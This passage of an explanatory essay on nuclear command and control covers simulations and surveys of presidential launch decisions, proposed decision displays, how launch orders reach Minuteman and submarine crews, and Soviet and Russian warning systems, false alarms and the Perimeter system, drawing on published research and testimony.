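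Weiner's explanation is that people in a crisis fall back on familiar language and institutional habits, and so try to protect military assets instead of human lives. According to a seminar summary from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, she and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally. They also interviewed the players afterwards and deposited the transcripts in a research archive (Weiner and Kütt 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*).

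The simulation seems to affect people. Richard Burt, a former American arms control negotiator, said that players "come out a changed person". But players know that nobody will die, and some may launch because they think the game calls for it. Global Zero, a group co-founded by Blair that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the project.

The design also limits what the results can show about jamming. Weiner and Kütt gave players a countdown, a voice demanding an answer and a choice of strikes, so the simulation shows how people behave under such pressure but not whether presidents face it. If Blair describes the real call correctly, the simulation is reasonably accurate. If the real call has become the calmer conversation that Chambers and colleagues describe, the simulation probably exaggerates how often a president would launch.

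Real presidents have more experience of grave decisions than students do, but they may have had little practice at this one. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people who would advise a president had little exposure to the process, and that its language and procedures might confuse even skilled policy makers. President Carter did take part in one exercise, and according to a retired general who stood next to him, he reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack, which all but guaranteed that the Soviet Union would fire everything it had left.

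Some evidence points the other way. Blair writes that officers notified Presidents Bush and Obama several times of ambiguous missile launches while the missiles were in flight, and neither president ordered an attack. Those launches were much less alarming than the one in the simulation, so they are weak evidence of how a president would react to hundreds of missiles.

### How the list changes the choice

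Other experiments tested whether the options listed affect the decision. In a survey experiment, Weiner offered some people only nuclear strikes and told others they could also choose not to launch. More people declined to launch when that choice was listed, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that people under pressure may not think of refusing unless someone mentions it.

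Some respondents may have thought that the survey required them to pick a strike. A president knows that nobody can force a choice, so the effect would probably be weaker in a real call. But a card for not launching would be easy to add.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 Americans about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the survey's scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 percent when it would kill 2 million. The researchers call this weak response to larger numbers psychic numbing.

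When people were shown both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent. The smaller strike's 100,000 deaths looked moderate next to the larger one's 2 million. Marketers use this decoy effect when they add a poor offer to a price list to make another look better.

An earlier survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, published in 2017, found much higher approval for similar strikes, at 56 and 48 percent. Support therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers pose the question, although in both surveys it fell only a little when the deaths rose twentyfold. Both surveys also asked about starting a nuclear war rather than responding to a warning, so neither predicts how often a president would retaliate. The decoy effect is more likely to apply to a president, who would also be comparing a few options side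 by side. If planners added a very large attack to the cards, they could make a large one seem restrained by comparison.

### Screens and AI

In 2019 the president was still likely to receive the most urgent briefings by voice or video call, without the visual aids used in hurricane briefings. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had called for better information displays and data analysis to support the president. A military requirements council approved general specifications for a display tool early that year, and the Air Force was leading its development by June 2019, according to Chambers and colleagues. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly since then whether the tool is in use.

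Chambers and colleagues thought such a tool could give the president more time to deliberate by clarifying the situation sooner. It would have to use reliable data, work wherever the president was, keep up with events and suit the particular president. It would also have to be detailed enough to be accurate but simple enough to use.

A display that merges everything into one simple picture could hide conflicting information from the president. Officers recognised the false alarms of June 1980 partly because different command posts were seeing different numbers. The display ought to show which sensors have reported an attack and which have not.

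More accurate information would not solve every problem. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information and amplifying known weaknesses of human judgement, even if a person still makes the decision. In one of their examples, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, which adds to the worries of an already anxious official, who suspects that the movement is preparation for something worse.

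Slovic and Lin base part of this argument on the Iran survey, in which people had exact casualty figures but gave them little weight. This supports their claim that accurate information is not enough. The survey did not involve AI, so the claim that AI would make these weaknesses worse remains a prediction. The prediction is plausible for a president who has only minutes, because every additional report takes time to absorb. Slovic and Lin also worry about a current Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options, because this could make a nuclear strike more likely.

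The same research suggests using a display to show the president alternatives to a nuclear strike. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente recommend putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. They would also add non-nuclear responses and have someone independent challenge the president's reasoning. The extra choices would take none of the president's time, but an independent challenge would, and they also want some deliberate delay to allow for slower thinking. A delay would be easy to arrange in a crisis lasting days, but during a missile attack it would mean accepting that the missiles in the silos might be lost.

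## Sending the order to the missile crews

After the president chooses an option, officers in the Pentagon's war room turn the spoken choice into an emergency action message. Blair estimates that they take about two minutes to write and send it, and that the missile crews take about two more to act on it. Published estimates for this stage range from 3 to 15 minutes.

### Writing and sending the message

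The message can be short because most of it refers to things the crews already have. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a history of the crews' equipment, it probably contains the chosen option, the codes, and a timing plan that keeps missiles from destroying one another. The launch procedure is classified, and the article describes its account as a guess from public information. It also cites a partly declassified military manual that has 11 kinds of message for ordering nuclear strikes and 6 for ending them. A message ending a strike could presumably stop only the weapons that had not yet been launched.

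If an attack disabled the war room, the alternate centre in Maryland would formally be next in line to send the order, followed by the E-4B, the president's airborne command post. Blair expects that in practice Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska would take over, because it is always on high alert and better equipped. Strategic Command normally retransmits the Pentagon's order. In one exercise, according to Blair, it mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The crews' code check would catch that mistake only if the practice order lacked valid codes.

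The order travels over several links at once, because no single link is both fast and likely to survive an attack. Air Force Space Command's *Extremely High Frequency (EHF) Capability for the ICBM Launch Control Centers* (1997), a requirements document for a new satellite terminal, describes their weaknesses. The main network, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), was fast but depended on unprotected landlines. Low-frequency radio could reach buried antennas during a nuclear war, but it was extremely slow. Nuclear explosions would disrupt the older satellite links by disturbing the upper atmosphere.

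An order half a tweet long, as Blair describes it, is about 140 characters, or roughly 1,100 bits. A landline carrying 2,400 bits a second would deliver it in half a second, while a radio link carrying 10 bits a second would need almost two minutes. An attack that cut the landlines could therefore take up several times as much of the crews' time as any check they perform.

### What a Minuteman crew does

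The order reaches two officers in an underground launch control centre. They are responsible for ten Minuteman missiles, each in its own unstaffed silo several kilometres away. Five centres form a squadron, and any of them can command all 50 of the squadron's missiles.

An alarm sounds, and the officers decode the message and compare its codes with those kept in a safe with two locks. If the codes match, they take out the launch keys and, if necessary, set the missiles to the plan named in the order.

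They then enable the missiles, unlocking them so that they will accept a launch command. In the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes an officer who compares this to cocking a pistol. In Nuclear Companion's reconstruction, the officers enter the unlock code from the order, and the computer generates six letters and shows three on each officer's screen. Each officer has to type the three letters on his or her own screen within a time limit.

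Finally, the officers turn a key and three other switches together, which sends the missiles a "launch vote". Once a second crew in the squadron has also voted, the launch proceeds automatically. Gas generators force open the 80-ton silo doors, and the motors ignite. The crew's whole task takes less than five minutes, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, which describes the Cold War procedure at Delta One, a launch centre in South Dakota.

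Blair's timeline leaves little slack:

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
| 18 to 20 | The war room writes and sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | The crews check it, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | ICBMs leave their silos in a preset sequence |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads land |
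| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to launch |

The last ICBM launches zero to three minutes before the first warheads arrive. If the order reached the crews four minutes late, some missiles would still be in their silos when the first warheads arrived.

### Why submarines take longer

The first submarine missiles in Blair's timeline leave at least 13 minutes after the first ICBMs. Part of the delay comes from receiving the order. Seawater blocks all but very low radio frequencies. These frequencies, which are also used to reach the silos, carry little information per second. Aircraft trailing long wire antennas can transmit on them if an attack has destroyed the stations on land.

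A submarine crew also has more to do than a Minuteman crew. A Minuteman's guidance system can run continuously from a known starting point because its silo never moves. A submarine has to rise to launch depth, hold steady and give its missiles an exact position before they can aim. It then fires one missile every 15 seconds, so a boat with 20 missiles needs almost five minutes to launch them all.

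The delay matters little, because submarines at sea, unlike the silos, do not have to fire before the warheads land.

### Locks, keys and votes

Air Force officers told Wiese that a launch must happen when the president orders it, whatever goes wrong, and must never happen otherwise. These aims conflict because every check added to this path helps prevent a launch the president hasn't ordered but could also hinder one he has.

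The two-person rule, which requires two people to act together, adds almost no delay. At Delta One, the key switches were 12 feet apart so that one officer could not turn both at once. On the consoles installed in the 1990s, the officers sit side by side, but they must move four switches within two seconds of each other, which takes four hands.

The second crew's vote also adds little delay, because every crew gets the order at about the same time and works through it in parallel. It barely reduces reliability either. Space Command required the new satellite terminal to have at least a 90 percent chance of receiving a message correctly. Suppose that each of a squadron's five crews had only that one link, and that their failures were unrelated. The chance that fewer than two crews received the order would be

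0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.00046,

or about 1 in 2,200. A nuclear attack could make the failures related, by destroying several centres or disrupting the satellite link to all of them.

The voting requirement could delay a launch if only one crew survived. Wiese quotes an officer saying that "one crew can't launch by themselves," but according to Nuclear Companion, a single vote takes effect after a timer runs out if no other crew responds. The timer's length is not public. This exception helps ensure that an authorised launch takes place, and the wait gives other crews time to stop an unauthorised one. Any crew can send a command that blocks a launch, although several crews together can override a crew that tries to block a valid order.

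The coded lock places a stronger limit on the crews. According to Nuclear Companion, each launch centre held the complete code for enabling its missiles until 1977. Since then, part of the code has had to arrive in the order, so crews who wanted to launch on their own would not have all of it. Typing in the code takes seconds. The greater drawback is that loyal crews cannot launch either if every command post that holds the code is destroyed. This is one reason for keeping backup command posts, including aircraft that can send launch commands to the silos by radio.

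According to a popular story, the unlock code was eight zeros for years, which would have made the lock useless. An anonymous commenter on Nuclear Companion's article objects that the panel had only six dials. The objection is specific and the commenter seems to know the equipment, but it is weak evidence without a name or a document.

The coded lock may also have saved labour. In the mid-1970s the Strategic Air Command (SAC) cut its Minuteman crew numbers by a third, partly by letting one officer sleep during a shift. SAC modified the equipment so that the officer who was awake could not launch alone.

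In these checks, the crew judges whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise, so a valid order based on a false alarm would pass every check. The Air Force screens crew members for reliability, and Wiese writes that the screening removes both people who might launch without orders and people who might not turn their keys when told to. Captain Ana Garzon, who manages launch codes at a base in Wyoming, told the Department of Defense's website that crews train until the response is automatic: "We're not even going to have to think about it."

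### From loudspeakers to message processors

Cold War crews at Delta One heard their orders as coded speech over a loudspeaker. Reading 140 characters aloud at two a second takes more than a minute, and a listener can mishear a letter. Messages also came out on a separate printer for each communications system, and the officers had to collect and compare the copies.

SACCS, originally named after the Strategic Air Command, used computers to relay messages from headquarters to the bases and launch centres. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* reports that it became fully operational in January 1968. GAO's *Information Technology*, a 2016 audit of ageing government computers, listed the system as 53 years old, which would date it to 1963, probably the start of the programme.

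Changing a missile's target was much slower than sending it an order. At first a team had to drive to each silo with a new computer tape and realign the guidance system by hand. This took 16 to 24 hours for one missile and 45 days for the whole force, according to Nuclear Companion. In the 1970s SAC installed the Command Data Buffer, which let a launch crew send new target data to a missile by cable. Installation at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota finished on 30 June 1976, according to *Appendix 3.6 Wing III Chronology* (2016), which is based on Air Force records.

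The new system could retarget a missile in 25 minutes, but only one at a time in each squadron. A squadron's fifty missiles would therefore take almost 21 hours. Squadrons could work in parallel, so the Air Force estimated 20.5 hours for the whole force. This was a huge improvement for a war lasting days, but too slow when warheads were 20 minutes away. A missile could switch targets within seconds only if the new target was already in its memory, and a Minuteman III held four sets of targets. A president who wanted to launch on warning could order almost any attack that planners had loaded in advance, but would hardly have time for a new one.

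The Air Force next automated message handling inside the launch centre. SAC complained in 1987 that years of separate additions to the equipment had left crews with "task saturation" and "confusion". The Air Force replaced the old equipment with a single console called REACT (Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting) and declared the main version fully operational in July 1996. The console receives orders over three digital channels, discards duplicates, sounds an alarm and displays the text.

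It is less clear that REACT made launches faster. Nuclear Companion's article says crews on the older equipment had to leave their seats to fetch messages. In a comment under the article, a reader who identified himself as a former crew commander at Minot wrote that his crew never needed to, and that they "would have dusted" a REACT crew. He may be nostalgic, but he had used the older equipment, and the article gives no measured times for either system.

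The console still relies on people to turn an order into a launch. One processor handles incoming orders and another controls the missiles. Another former crew commander wrote in the comments that no electronic link lets the first start a launch. This fits the article's description of officers decoding the order and typing in the codes themselves. The Air Force automated the work before and after these manual steps, so automating them too would take a deliberate change to the design.

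### The worldwide command computers

The Pentagon had more trouble connecting the computers of all its commands. The World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) covered sensors, command posts, computers and communications for both conventional and nuclear forces. In the early 1960s, WWMCCS had about 158 different computer systems at 81 locations, and they could not exchange data efficiently, according to GAO's *The World Wide Military Command And Control Information System* (1981).

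To fix the problem, the Pentagon bought standard Honeywell computers in October 1971, ten months after GAO had warned that it was passing over better technology. The machines were designed for batch processing, which runs jobs one after another. If ten six-minute jobs are ahead of an urgent question, the answer takes at least an hour. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command And Control System* (1980) called this "a genuine bottleneck" in a crisis. GAO also found the network between the computers unreliable, partly because they were designed for batch processing.

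The Department of Defense had dismissed an earlier GAO report on these problems as inaccurate and misleading, but its *Modernization of the WWMCCS Information System (WIS)* (1981) acknowledged much the same problems. In a survey, users did not consider the computers' support in a fast-moving crisis "adequate or responsive". They also said they could hardly do their jobs without the machines, and that late or inaccurate reports from the forces were a more basic problem than the hardware.

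These failures probably threatened the launch order less than the information it would be based on. The Pentagon's list of typical uses for the computers included preparing the nuclear war plan, tracking forces and booking cargo flights, but not relaying launch orders to crews. GAO also cited NORAD's false alarms as a sign of wider weaknesses in the command computers.

Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, blames organisation more than technology for the system's problems. The Army, Navy and Air Force each kept enough control to build what suited them, and the Pentagon defended this as an "evolutionary approach". By the late 1970s the Pentagon was worried enough to ask about 30 academics, including anthropologists and mathematicians, for advice. SACCS may have lasted so long because it had a much narrower job.

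### Replacing the floppy disks

In 2016 SACCS still ran on an IBM Series/1 computer from the 1970s and used 8-inch floppy disks. The Pentagon planned to replace the disks by 2017 and the whole system by 2020, according to The Hill's *US nuclear emergency messaging system still uses floppy disks*. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in June 2019. It kept the IBM computer and was still looking for a replacement for the system that October, Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*.

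Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron that runs SACCS, told Insinna that the system's age protected it: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." Lacking an IP address does protect SACCS from attacks over the internet, but not from sabotage by an insider or from wear. Spare parts had become hard to find, and technicians spent hours repairing individual circuit boards under microscopes.

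The Air Force has since begun moving SACCS to commercial equipment. Oakes's *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* describes a new data centre for the system in Nebraska and a planned operations centre to defend the network. In the article, Rossi warned that it would be "dangerous to assume" that crews could run commercial systems the way they ran the old one. Modernising SACCS may make it easier both to repair and to attack.

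Replacing the rest of the NC3 network is a much larger job. The Congressional Budget Office projected that modernising command, control, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion from 2025 to 2034, about 8 percent of the $946 billion it expected the United States to spend on nuclear forces over the decade (CBO, 2025). The $79 billion includes warning systems as well as the links that carry orders. One contract, for communications on the E-4B, could be worth up to $984 million and run until June 2037 (Bennet, *Joint Venture to Continue Modernization of USAF E-4B*, 2026).

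Schedules have been a problem for years. In 2017 GAO found that four of the Air Force's eight NC3 programmes had compressed timetables that might lead to delays, according to ExecutiveGov. The new Sentinel missile, which is meant to replace Minuteman, is even further behind. The Washington Times (2026) reported that its first flight had slipped four years to March 2028. According to *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026), the Air Force expected to field it in the early 2030s and make a new decision on the programme by the end of 2026. Until Sentinel is fielded, Minuteman crews will continue to use launch consoles designed in the 1980s and 1990s.

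The Air Force has disclosed little about which relay functions it is automating now. Space Command's 1997 requirements called for a terminal that would automatically reconnect to its satellite after losing the signal and pass orders straight to the REACT console. In 2019 Rossi would confirm only that recent changes to SACCS had improved "speed or connectivity". Air Force programmers were also rewriting the software that launch crews see. These changes automate how an order is delivered and displayed, but the crew still checks the code and turns the keys.

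## The Soviet, Russian and Chinese chains

American missile crews have to check an order and turn their keys before their missiles launch. The Soviet Union built a system that could fire missiles from their silos without the crews, but it also added a step the Americans did not have. Soviet leaders had to send a "preliminary command" that connected the launch network before anyone could launch.

Few documents about this system are public. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, described it in his 2003 book *C3*. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, draws on Yarynich's book, memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

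### From the satellites to the leaders

The Soviet Union began a major early-warning radar programme in the late 1960s and started developing warning satellites a few years later. The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), formally entered service in December 1982. Its satellites followed long elliptical orbits and took turns monitoring the American missile fields. They could not cover every part of the ocean from which a submarine might fire, so for some attacks the radars would give the first warning.

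A satellite warning passed through four command centres. The first, Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, ran the satellites. It reported to the headquarters of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff, the body that directs the armed forces. Computers sorted the alarms into levels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Podvig thinks that the most serious alarms went all the way up automatically and that the officers' assessments followed.

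*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes the terminals that the leaders would use. The highest-ranking officers had Krokus terminals, which displayed the size of an attack and the areas where the warheads would probably land. Krokus only gave information, and the leaders gave orders through a separate system, Kazbek, which had terminals for the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

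The Cheget, Russia's "nuclear briefcase", is the portable Kazbek terminal, as Ryabikhin explains in the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. A Cheget can transmit a command, which the American nuclear football, as Blair describes it, cannot. The three Cheget holders confer over a secure network called Kavkaz.

### The preliminary command

In peacetime the Soviet launch network could not physically carry a launch order. If an alarm reached the General Staff and seemed valid, the duty officer would set up a conference call among the leaders. If they agreed, they would use their terminals to send the preliminary command, which connected the command posts to the missiles. Podvig stresses that this command did not launch anything, so the leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence.

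The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, which it expected from sensors detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could still choose not to respond. Gennady Khromov, an official who worked on Soviet missile programmes from the 1960s, told Podvig that the leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

The 2001 chapter describes another lock, which prevented the leader from issuing a launch order, or the codes that went with it, until the warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. Normally this required the satellites to detect launches and the radars to confirm them. The radars could produce the signal alone, but they would probably have to track the missiles for longer and meet stricter criteria.

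This lock also made it harder for one person to start a war. In a Soviet first strike there would be no American missiles to detect, so officers at the central command post would have to create the "missile attack" signal by hand, on orders from both the leader and the defence minister. An American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. However, a false signal that got past the radars would open the Soviet lock during a false alarm, when it was most needed.

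The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but nobody could test whether they had met that target.

In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Blair (1997) described two ways the General Staff could carry out the leaders' launch order. The General Staff could send the codes to missile commanders, who would perform the launch, or fire the land-based missiles by remote control from war rooms around Moscow. A computer network called Signal-A could also re-aim every silo missile in ten seconds. Podvig, who disagrees with Blair about a great deal, also believes that individual missiles could launch without action by their local crews.

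Blair put the whole process at 15 minutes, with three or four minutes to detect an attack and another three or four for the leaders to decide. He testified that in the early 1980s Soviet engineers had tested a link that would let political leaders fire some ICBMs without going through the General Staff, to save a few more minutes. The Soviets feared that the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany, could destroy the leadership in Moscow.

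### Sunlight over Montana, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at Serpukhov-15 reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more and raised the alarm to "missile attack".

The officer in charge was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was mainly a software specialist and deputy head of the department that wrote the system's algorithms, but he also took regular 12-hour shifts in the control room. His centre checked the satellites' warnings and reported to the headquarters above it, but had no authority to launch anything.

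In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol worked out a probable cause. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, across the edge of the earth. The designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But that night the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds over Malmstrom could have reflected far more sunlight into the sensor than usual. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted separate missiles.

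A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, which fits this explanation. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same fields from a second angle. This also fits, because sunlight that dazzled one satellite would not dazzle the other.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and programs and found no fault. But the operators could also look at the satellite's picture, and they saw no missiles in it. Petrov told the army's command centre that the alarm was false. He later explained that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, that the Americans would hardly start a war with five missiles, and that the new system was known to make mistakes. The designers had been proud that a computer, rather than a person, would judge whether a launch was real, but Petrov knew the software well enough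 to distrust it.

Soviet radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, so they could not have detected an ICBM from Montana for about the first half of its flight. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists the lack of radar detection among the reasons for doubting the alarm. This was weak evidence in the first few minutes, when the radars would have detected nothing even in a real attack, but it would have become very strong after 15 minutes.

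Podvig concludes that the alarm appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, and Petrov recalled people calling him to ask for more information. The General Staff therefore probably had the warning before Petrov added his judgement that it was false, although popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war by not passing it on.

If he had confirmed the alarm, officers at three higher command centres could still have rejected it. If none of them had, the leaders would have held their conference call and might have sent the preliminary command. The General Staff would then have waited for explosions, which would not have come. Podvig found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the warning, and he calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated".

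His earlier judgement was more alarming. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear what launch arrangements were in force that night. How close it came to disaster depends mainly on whether Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before launching. Even if they were prepared to fire on warning, the radars would have had to confirm the attack, and clouds over Montana could not have caused a false alarm on radar. Petrov probably wasn't the last barrier to a launch, but he stopped the process early, in a very tense autumn, without knowing what anyone above him would do.

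There had been other false alarms. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar station in the Soviet Far East ran the computer in training mode to impress a visiting Communist Party official, without telling headquarters. The exercise showed missiles coming from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. The incident came nearly two years before NORAD's exercise data appeared on live screens. In March 1979 a Soviet computer treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm led Soviet leaders to begin the launch procedure.

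In the mid-1970s, a fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles. Officers at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. This is reassuring about false orders, but it also suggests that officers might have hesitated over a real one.

### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

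Early on 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than any previously launched from the site. It flew north and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, where the Russian radar at Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula could track it. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the message apparently never reached the radar's operators.

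*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) gives the best-known account. It reports that radar operators feared the rocket was a missile from an American submarine, which could hit Moscow within 15 minutes. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in an emergency. When the rocket's stages separated, the operators thought they might be seeing several missiles. After about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response, senior officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea.

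The radar part of this story is plausible. A rocket takes roughly 11 minutes to climb to 1,500 kilometres, so it would still have been rising after eight. But once its motors had burned out, the radar could already calculate where it would land. The operators needed enough tracking data to be sure of its direction, and every new stage or piece of debris gave them another object to follow.

Yeltsin's part is doubtful. He announced the next day that he had used the briefcase to speak to his commanders, but Podvig found that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story had confirmed this. Podvig also found some evidence that officers had only demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. That evidence comes from a message Podvig received in 2014 from Blair, whose own article had done much to spread the more dramatic version.

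Other reports from the day were also unreliable. The Russian news agency Interfax quoted a defence ministry source as saying that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had no such defences in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later.

The radar almost certainly raised an alarm, and news of the launch seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow. The evidence for anything further is weak. Podvig argues that if the leaders did hold a conference call, the standard procedure would have allowed them at most to send the preliminary command. No account claims that they sent it. Blair and colleagues' article included a minute-by-minute timeline in which a Russian warhead destroys Washington. They labelled the timeline as fictional from the moment the Russian president orders a launch, but it helped make the incident look closer to war than the evidence supports.

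### How Perimeter works

If a country waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, the first ones might kill the people who are supposed to give the order. The Soviet Union built a backup system, Perimeter, for this case. It is often known as the "dead hand".

The leaders have to switch it on, and in peacetime it cannot launch anything. During a crisis, or after a warning of attack, they can give a reserve command post advance permission to order a launch, probably as part of the preliminary command. They can then wait to see whether the attack is real, knowing that their deaths would not prevent a response.

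The reserve post may act on that permission only if its equipment confirms that it has lost contact with the leaders and with the General Staff's central command post, and if a separate sensor network detects nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The network apparently measures ground tremors and other effects of such explosions. If the leaders are still in contact, the decision stays with them.

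Then the duty crew decides. Podvig writes that it is unknown how much freedom the crew has, but that someone in the chain of command would still have to assess the situation as a whole. That person could ask questions that sensor data cannot settle, such as whether a single explosion was an accident and whether the telephones had failed for an ordinary reason.

If the crew decides to launch, it fires command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. The missiles in the silos can receive the signal and launch with nobody present, and submarines and bombers can probably receive it too. The order therefore gets through even if an attack has destroyed every cable and radio station on the ground.

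Many accounts describe the whole process as automatic. The Moscow Times (2020) cited reports that Perimeter would trigger ICBM launches automatically. Rijmenants (2010), on a hobbyist's website, wrote that once leaders had removed a block, the command rockets would launch if sensors detected a flash, a tremor or radiation. He relied on an interview with Vitaly Kataev, a former Communist Party official who had worked on arms policy.

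Other accounts of Perimeter include a human decision. In a 2009 *Wired* article, summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the journalist Nicholas Thompson wrote that the decision would fall to one man in a hidden bunker. Blair told Congress that Perimeter ensured "quasi-automatic" retaliation, a phrase that does not specify what the crew would do.

The two versions probably got mixed up because the designers did consider an automatic mode. According to the 2001 chapter, under the original plan the command rockets would launch by themselves if leaders activated Perimeter and then sent no order to stop within a set time. The authorities rejected this mode partly because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the countdown.

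A 1985 memo by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department that supervised the arms industry, supports this history. Podvig published it in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on his website. Belyakov complained that the leadership had paid too little attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would switch on in a crisis after notifying the enemy. He would hardly have complained if the system already existed.

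The memo does not rule out a change after 1985. But nobody has produced comparable evidence that the Soviet Union or Russia ever adopted the automatic mode, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. Perimeter probably automated the sending of the order and the firing of the missiles, but left a small group of officers to decide whether to launch.

Perimeter was also meant to make a launch on a false warning less likely, and Blair testified that Russia had adopted it for that purpose. A leader who receives an unclear warning can wait if he trusts the backup. This works only if people further down the chain are ready to launch without him, so the protection against a hasty president depends on the judgement of officers who are unknown outside the system.

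### Did Moscow plan to launch on warning?

Blair told Congress in 1997 that launch on warning was the main option for Russia's strategic forces. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union never relied on it and that Russia may not either. The disagreement matters because a false alarm is much more dangerous if leaders are prepared to fire before anything has exploded.

Part of the dispute is about how to translate *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, which Western writers usually call launch on warning. Soviet planners placed it between a strike launched before enemy warheads landed and one launched after the whole attack was over. Khromov explained in handwritten notes that it meant launching the missiles that had survived so far, after some warheads had landed and their explosions had provided the necessary proof. On this definition, Soviet officers could practise the option for years without planning to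 fire on a warning alone.

Podvig also draws evidence from how the Soviet Union chose its strategy. In the late 1960s rival missile designers fought over the country's next missiles in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A high-level commission settled it by rejecting launch on warning and recommending that the Soviet Union ride out an attack and then retaliate. American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, so the Soviet Union had little need to launch quickly. From the early 1980s it spent heavily on strengthening its missiles so that they could launch while nearby silos were being hit, which would have been an odd priority if it expected to launch before any warheads arrived.

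Geography also made it harder for the Soviet Union to launch on warning. The United States had radars in Greenland and England, thousands of kilometres closer to the Soviet missile fields, while Soviet radars were on Soviet soil. Satellites could detect an ICBM launch much sooner than radars, but a commander who wanted radar confirmation would still have to wait until the missiles came within radar range. The satellites might not help at all against a missile launched from a nearby submarine.

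Blair's argument starts from how much of Russia's missile force would survive an attack. By 1997 the Russian navy usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, according to Blair and colleagues. About 40 regiments of truck-mounted missiles, with nine missiles each, sat in garages, where they were easier to destroy than missiles in silos. The General Staff had concluded that unless it launched on warning, it might be left with only a small fraction of the force, and possibly none. Blair added that American observers had watched the Russian command system in many quick-launch exercises.

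Podvig replies that a small fraction was enough. He cites a Soviet estimate that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If the aim was to guarantee terrible damage in return, rather than to destroy American missiles before they could fire, the prospect of losing most of the force did not require a quick decision. This argument is good for the Soviet Union at its strongest but less convincing for the mid-1990s, when Russia had so few submarines and mobile missiles out of an attacker's reach.

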